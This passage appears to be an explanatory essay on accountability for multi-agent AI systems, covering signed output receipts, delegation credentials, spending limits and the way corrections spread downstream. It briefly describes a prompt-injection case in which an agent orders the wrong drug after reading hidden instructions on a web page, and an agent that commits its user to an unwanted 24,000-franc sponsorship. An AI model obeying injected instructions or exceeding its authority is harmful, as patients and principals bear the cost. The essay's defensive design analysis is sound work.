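After an injury, each company has a reason to change its records or deny that it sent a message. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes signed receipts to prevent this. The clinic's server, which the agent does not control, calculates a hash of each outgoing message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message. The server signs a record containing the hash, the time, the clinic's identity and a reference to the previous link. If the clinic later claims it sent "30 mg daily in three doses", an investigator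 can hash that text and see that the result does not match the signed record. Someone must still keep the original message, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

A second kind of record shows who delegated work to whom. In a simple version, each new link signs a reference to the one before it. But a thief who stole the wholesaler's signing key could release a dangerous substitute and produce a valid-looking record that the pharmacy had ordered it. Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign each handover between them, so the pharmacy's missing signature would expose the forgery unless the thief also had the pharmacy's key.

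The signatures add little delay. In a test of 30 tasks with a live language model, the average time was 813 milliseconds with this evidence and 771 without it. By comparison, Barrak's structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models, apparently mainly because three models did the work of one. Companies therefore have little basis for objecting that signing handovers is too slow, although these were small prototype tests and did not include managing keys across thousands of companies.

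### Tying an agent to a person

The record also has to show that the first agent in the chain was acting for someone. *HDP* (2026) and similar proposals use a delegation credential, a signed digital document that states who authorised an agent and what it may do. In *HDP*, every agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, so any recipient can check the whole sequence back to the person who authorised the first agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also gives the authority an expiry date, so an agent cannot keep acting on permission its owner gave months ago.

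Some schemes let an agent pass on only part of its authority. If the pharmacy allows its purchasing agent to spend $500 on a substitute drug, that agent could authorise a broker to spend $300 but not $600. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys these methods and distinguishes between establishing whom an agent represents and limiting what it may do. If the agent had a valid identity but no limits, the wholesaler would know which pharmacy to bill, but the agent could still order too much.

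Limits can fail when many agents act at the same time. Suppose the pharmacy allows orders of up to $500 each and $2,000 a day in total. Ten copies of its agent each check the daily total, see that nobody has spent anything, and order $450 of drugs. Every order is within the individual limit, but together they cost $4,500. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by reserving part of the daily allowance for each order before issuing a single-use permission. Four orders would go through, for a total of $1,800, and the system would refuse the rest. The paper also describes a Google protocol for payments by agents, in which the user's signed permission applies to the contents of a particular transaction.

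Such limits might have saved Sebastian Heyneman from the sponsorship his agent agreed to buy in Davos. If he had signed a credential with a limit of 1,000 francs and the organisers had checked it, they would have known the agent could not commit him to 24,000.

### Authorised acts can still be wrong

If Heyneman had set the limit at 30,000 francs, the sponsorship would have passed every check, even though he did not want it. The verification process in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) has the same limitation. It follows an ordered series of permissions back to a trusted source and returns "true" if they are valid and cover the action, but it does not check whether the action is sensible.

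Liu and Yu likewise state that their receipts cannot establish that an output was harmless. For example, an agent might order the wrong drug because it read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. If the agent had permission to place orders, the server correctly signed what it sent, and both companies had approved the connection, an investigator would find a complete and genuine record of a harmful order. The record would help her trace the order to the wholesaler's agent, but she would still need medical evidence to know that the order was wrong and the agent's inputs to know why.

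The name on a credential can also mislead investigators. A clinic could issue every agent's permission in the name of a junior pharmacist who has no power to change the software or its limits. Investigators who followed the signatures would then reach the person with the least control, much as prosecutors charged the driver in the Tempe crash and not Uber. A credential is better evidence of who gave permission if it also names the organisation and shows who set the limits.

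### Correcting everything downstream

Once an investigator has found the fault, the first remedy is usually to withdraw the faulty agent's authority. But if a clinic and a hospital share a pharmacy agent, the clinic should be able to withdraw its own permission without cutting off the hospital's patients. One method in the survey of access control allows this by keeping a shared agent active as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. Withdrawal stops new orders but does not cancel those the agent has already placed.

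For these, the clinic has to know who received its output. Most delegation records only link each agent to the one that gave it the task, which helps to find the cause but not to undo the damage. Liu and Yu's double signature could help, because the clinic would have to approve each handover to another company and could keep a list of these handovers. The clinic would not see copies that those companies later sent to others unless those companies kept similar lists.

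A correction can also get lost on the way. Suppose a clinic sends a mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy to three organisations, each of which passes it to two more, and the clinic then withdraws it. If each organisation that receives the correction has a 90% chance of acting on it and forwarding it, the six organisations further down the chain each have only an 81% chance of receiving the correction and acting on it. On average, about 1.4 of the nine copies will remain wrong. If every sender asked for confirmation and tried once more when none came, the chance at each link could rise to 99%, and nearly all the copies would be corrected.

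Correcting data does not undo the decisions that relied on it. Radboud Recharge reports that a change in Dutch personal records reaches all connected agencies within 24 hours, but this did not help the families in van Eck's study if the next agency was unwilling to reopen an old refusal. A correction should therefore trigger a review of each decision that used the earlier information, and of any debts or penalties that followed.

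Some researchers want a central office where citizens can report such errors. Van Eck opposes this because it would still leave individuals to discover the problem and start the process. She compares automated decisions to supermarket milk, which customers can buy without knowing how it was produced because they know it has to meet quality standards. Regular inspections would suit faults that affect many people, such as a badly programmed rule. They would be less likely to find one family's incorrect address, so that family would still need an official who could see the whole chain and had the authority to get every agency's decision changed.
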